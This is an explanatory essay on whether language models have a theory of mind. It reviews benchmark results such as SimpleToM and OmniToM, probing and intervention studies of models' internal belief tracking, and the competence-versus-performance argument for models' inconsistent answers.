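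The same inference answers all three: Mary can't see through the can, so she doesn't know. The model has to make this inference itself, because the stories avoid words like "see" and "notice". There are 1,147 of them, each two sentences long, based on ten everyday situations such as buying second-hand goods or visiting a doctor. The paper first appeared in 2024, but Gu and colleagues have since added newer models. These are some of the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%:

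| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o answered all three questions correctly for at most 15.3% of the stories. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, did worse on both of the harder questions than o1-preview, which came out about a year earlier.

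In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbour would do so "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, but it did not explain how the neighbour could know.

The near-perfect scores on what people know are weak evidence that the models follow the stories. Every story is about someone who is unaware of something, so the right answer to the first question is always no, and a model that always answers no would score 100%. Adding matching stories in which Mary opens the can and looks inside would prevent this.

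The last question has the opposite problem. The right answer is always that the action was reasonable, so a model that tends to disapprove of anything with a bad outcome will score close to zero. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, since a reader who knows about the mould may answer "not reasonable" to mean that buying the chips was a bad idea. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do, so the wording can't fully explain the models' inconsistency.

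The researchers then put the model's own answer about what Mary knows into the prompt for the other two questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on what she will do, and from 25% to 84% on whether her action was reasonable. GPT-4o's scores rose from 50% to 83% and from 15% to 42%. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less, and a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped.

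This is good evidence that Claude had the relevant knowledge but usually failed to recall it when needed. The reminder also gives away half the problem by hinting that Mary's ignorance matters, but Claude still had to work out what followed from it. GPT-4o and Llama stayed below 50% on the last question even with the reminder, so they must have had some further difficulty.

Scores also differed a lot between situations. In stories about healthcare, models predicted people's behaviour almost as well as they judged what people knew. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more careful about medical topics. If a model reasoned from one general idea of what people do when they are unaware of something, we would not expect it to do so much better on stories set in a clinic than on stories set in a supermarket.

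### Writing out everyone's beliefs

Three questions cover only a small part of what a reader understands about a story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, May 2026) asks models to list every relevant belief of each character, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In a separate task, models label beliefs from a reference list by features such as whether they are true, where they came from and who shares them. The test uses 895 stories from ToMBench and has 22,343 reference beliefs.

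A final answer can hide mistakes that a list of each character's beliefs reveals. For example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box and still write that Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, although Bob did not see the move. Bawatneh and colleagues found models that answered every question about a story correctly but treated a character as knowing about something that happened while that character was away.

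The score for the lists combines the share of the model's beliefs that match the reference list (*P*) with the share of the reference list that the model covers (*R*):

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In one story, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li occupies. In the researchers' example, all six of a model's statements match the reference, but they omit that the two are colleagues. The model therefore covers five of the six reference statements and scores 91%, even though it made no mistake about anyone's mental state.

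The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6% on the lists and answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models on the lists but last on the questions, with 54.0%. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of test capture different things. Much of the evidence for this comes from Gemma, because the correlation between the two rankings is 0.40 across all nine models but 0.81 without it. The other eight models therefore rank fairly similarly on both tests.

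The low scores on the lists don't mean that models get about 40% of beliefs wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference list, and its own lists scored only 72.9% on a small set of stories for which people had written the reference. GPT-5 decided which statements matched. When the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the order of the models hardly changed. (GPT-5 agreed with human judges more often, 88% of the time compared with 76%.)

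Models were better at listing the facts of a story than what particular characters believed. When they labelled beliefs, they had the most trouble judging whether a belief was private, shared or public. No model got more than 75% of these labels right, while most scored above 90% on the number of nested mental states. This fits the results from FANToM and StorySim, where models could often report what had happened but not who knew about it.

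A model's account of someone's beliefs can also be consistent but wrong. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that models' accounts of people's beliefs in a task-based dialogue were consistent from turn to turn but often ignored what was possible in the situation. Claude tended to add unsupported beliefs, while o3-mini left out many beliefs.

### Looking for beliefs inside the models

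Researchers who have access to a model's internals don't have to rely on what it writes. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some property from the model's internal activity. If *x* is the list of numbers that one attention head produces at the end of the prompt, the probe calculates

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* · *θ* + *b*)))

and training adjusts *θ* and *b* until *p* is high when the property is present and low when it is absent.

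Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, made simple videos of two characters moving between three rooms, in which a closed door blocks a character's view. They tested LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that accepts video and text. Probes on many attention heads in its middle and later layers could detect whether a statement matched what the main character had seen and whether it matched the full facts. Shifting the heads' activity in the direction the probes had found also raised the model's scores.

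Probes show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information to answer. In such simple videos, an attention head that only detected a closed door would let the probe predict a good deal about who had seen what.

Interventions, which change the model's internal activity and record the effect on its answer, provide better evidence that the model uses what a probe finds, but they can still be hard to interpret. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered the activity of Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Activity that their probes associated with perceiving and valuing emotions increased the most, while activity associated with analytical thinking decreased. They conclude that emotional understanding is behind successful theory of mind. But BigToM questions normally offer two answers, so even the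 improved accuracy may be no better than guessing, and the changes in activity may have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a whole answer step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. When the question is what Carla believes is in the cup, the model appears to do the following:

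1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that belong with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it looks for the drink stored with Carla's mark and the cup's mark, and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second".
4. It follows this mark back to the word "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on another story with the order reversed and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea" and tea came first. They then copied the model's activity at the end of that prompt into the original run. The model answered "tea" when they copied from a late layer, but "beer" when they copied from somewhat earlier layers. The second story did not mention beer, so the activity copied from the earlier layers must have represented "the first drink", which the model then looked up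 in the original story.

If the text states that Bob can see Carla, the model uses a further step of this kind to look up what she did and add it to what Bob knows. A model that only recognised familiar plots wouldn't need this systematic procedure. But the stories state who can see whom, and the prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if a character is unaware of something. Prakash and colleagues also studied only stories that the model had answered correctly. They found a reliable method for tracking which details belong to which character, but much less evidence of how models work out what somebody would notice.

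Sahin and colleagues, who found a general mechanism for detecting mismatches, included short computer programs in Python among their tests. The instruction *b = a.copy()* makes *b* a separate copy of the list *a*. If *a* changes later, *b* keeps the old values, much as Sally keeps her old belief. After *b = a*, both names refer to the same list, so a change to that list shows up under both.

The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between outdated and up-to-date copies, then added that difference while the model read a story about someone's beliefs. This shifted the model's answer towards the other location about 75% as strongly as adding a difference taken from belief stories. A difference taken from stories about photographs worked slightly better than the one from belief stories. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs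 than to outdated photographs, and many neuroscientists take this as a sign that the brain has processes specialised for thinking about minds.

A model that uses the same machinery for beliefs and Python programs could still have a theory of mind, since a theory can be made of general parts. If anything, a signal that works for people, photographs and programs is very abstract. But Sahin and colleagues used only three story plots with one change in each, and they haven't tested nested beliefs or stories as varied as ExploreToM's. They also don't know whether the mechanism develops during a model's initial training or afterwards. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) suggests that at least some of the ability develops during initial training, because larger models in the Olmo2 family did better on false-belief tasks before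 any later training.

Nearly all the studies of models' internals are about beliefs, and GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs were also the most similar across fruit and films. It did much worse on desires and on what Jason would do. In SimpleToM, models likewise inferred what Mary knew but failed to predict what she would do next. Perhaps models have a fairly general way of tracking beliefs but no equally general way of working out how beliefs and desires lead to actions. This is only a guess, because the evidence comes from different models and tests. Researchers could check it by tracing how a model predicts Jason's choice, as Prakash and colleagues did for beliefs about drinks.

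### Sound knowledge, used unreliably

People are not perfectly consistent either. Adults failed half of the altered stories that Strachan and colleagues gave them, and children who understand false belief may still fall back on a rule of thumb. Hu and colleagues point out that people sometimes multiply by recalling a memorised answer. It is therefore unfair to expect a correlation close to 1 from a model when nobody knows how high the correlation would be for people.

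But people do seem more consistent than the models tested so far, as the students in FANToM were. Human inconsistency also tends to look different. Someone who knows that Mary is unaware of the mould may occasionally mispredict what she will do, but ordinary slips wouldn't produce the wrong judgement in about 85% of cases, as happened with GPT-4o.

A better defence of the models is that inconsistent answers can come from unreliable use of sound knowledge. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, how well they use it on a particular occasion. Young children who fail a standard false-belief task sometimes pass an easier version, and psychologists don't conclude that they learned about beliefs in between. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) claims that language models likewise represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.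 Claude's improvement after the reminder in SimpleToM fits this explanation well.

Written stories may make such lapses more likely. Hu and colleagues note that psychologists often act out a scene for children with dolls, whereas a text contains only what someone chose to mention. Readers expect those details to matter. In a real supermarket, nobody would have mentioned the mould in Mary's story from SimpleToM, but it takes up half the text, so a model may predict that it will affect what happens next.

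The danger of this defence is that it can excuse any failure. To be useful, it has to predict something that could turn out to be false. For GPT-4o's two worlds, it does. If unreliable answers are the only reason why the correlation is low, then

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*k*₁ × *k*₂)

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the correlations between the model's answers to two wordings of the same questions, one for each world. Suppose GPT-4o really had one theory, so that *r*(true) = 1. To get an observed correlation of 0.48, *k*₁ and *k*₂ would have to be about 0.48 as well. GPT-4o would have to disagree with itself about fruit as much as it disagreed with itself between fruit and films.

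Researchers could find out by rewording the fruit stories and the film stories and rerunning both sets. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ were around 0.5, the model might well have a single theory that it applies erratically. If they were around 0.95, the true correlation would still be only about 0.51, and the model would be treating the two sets of stories differently for a more systematic reason.
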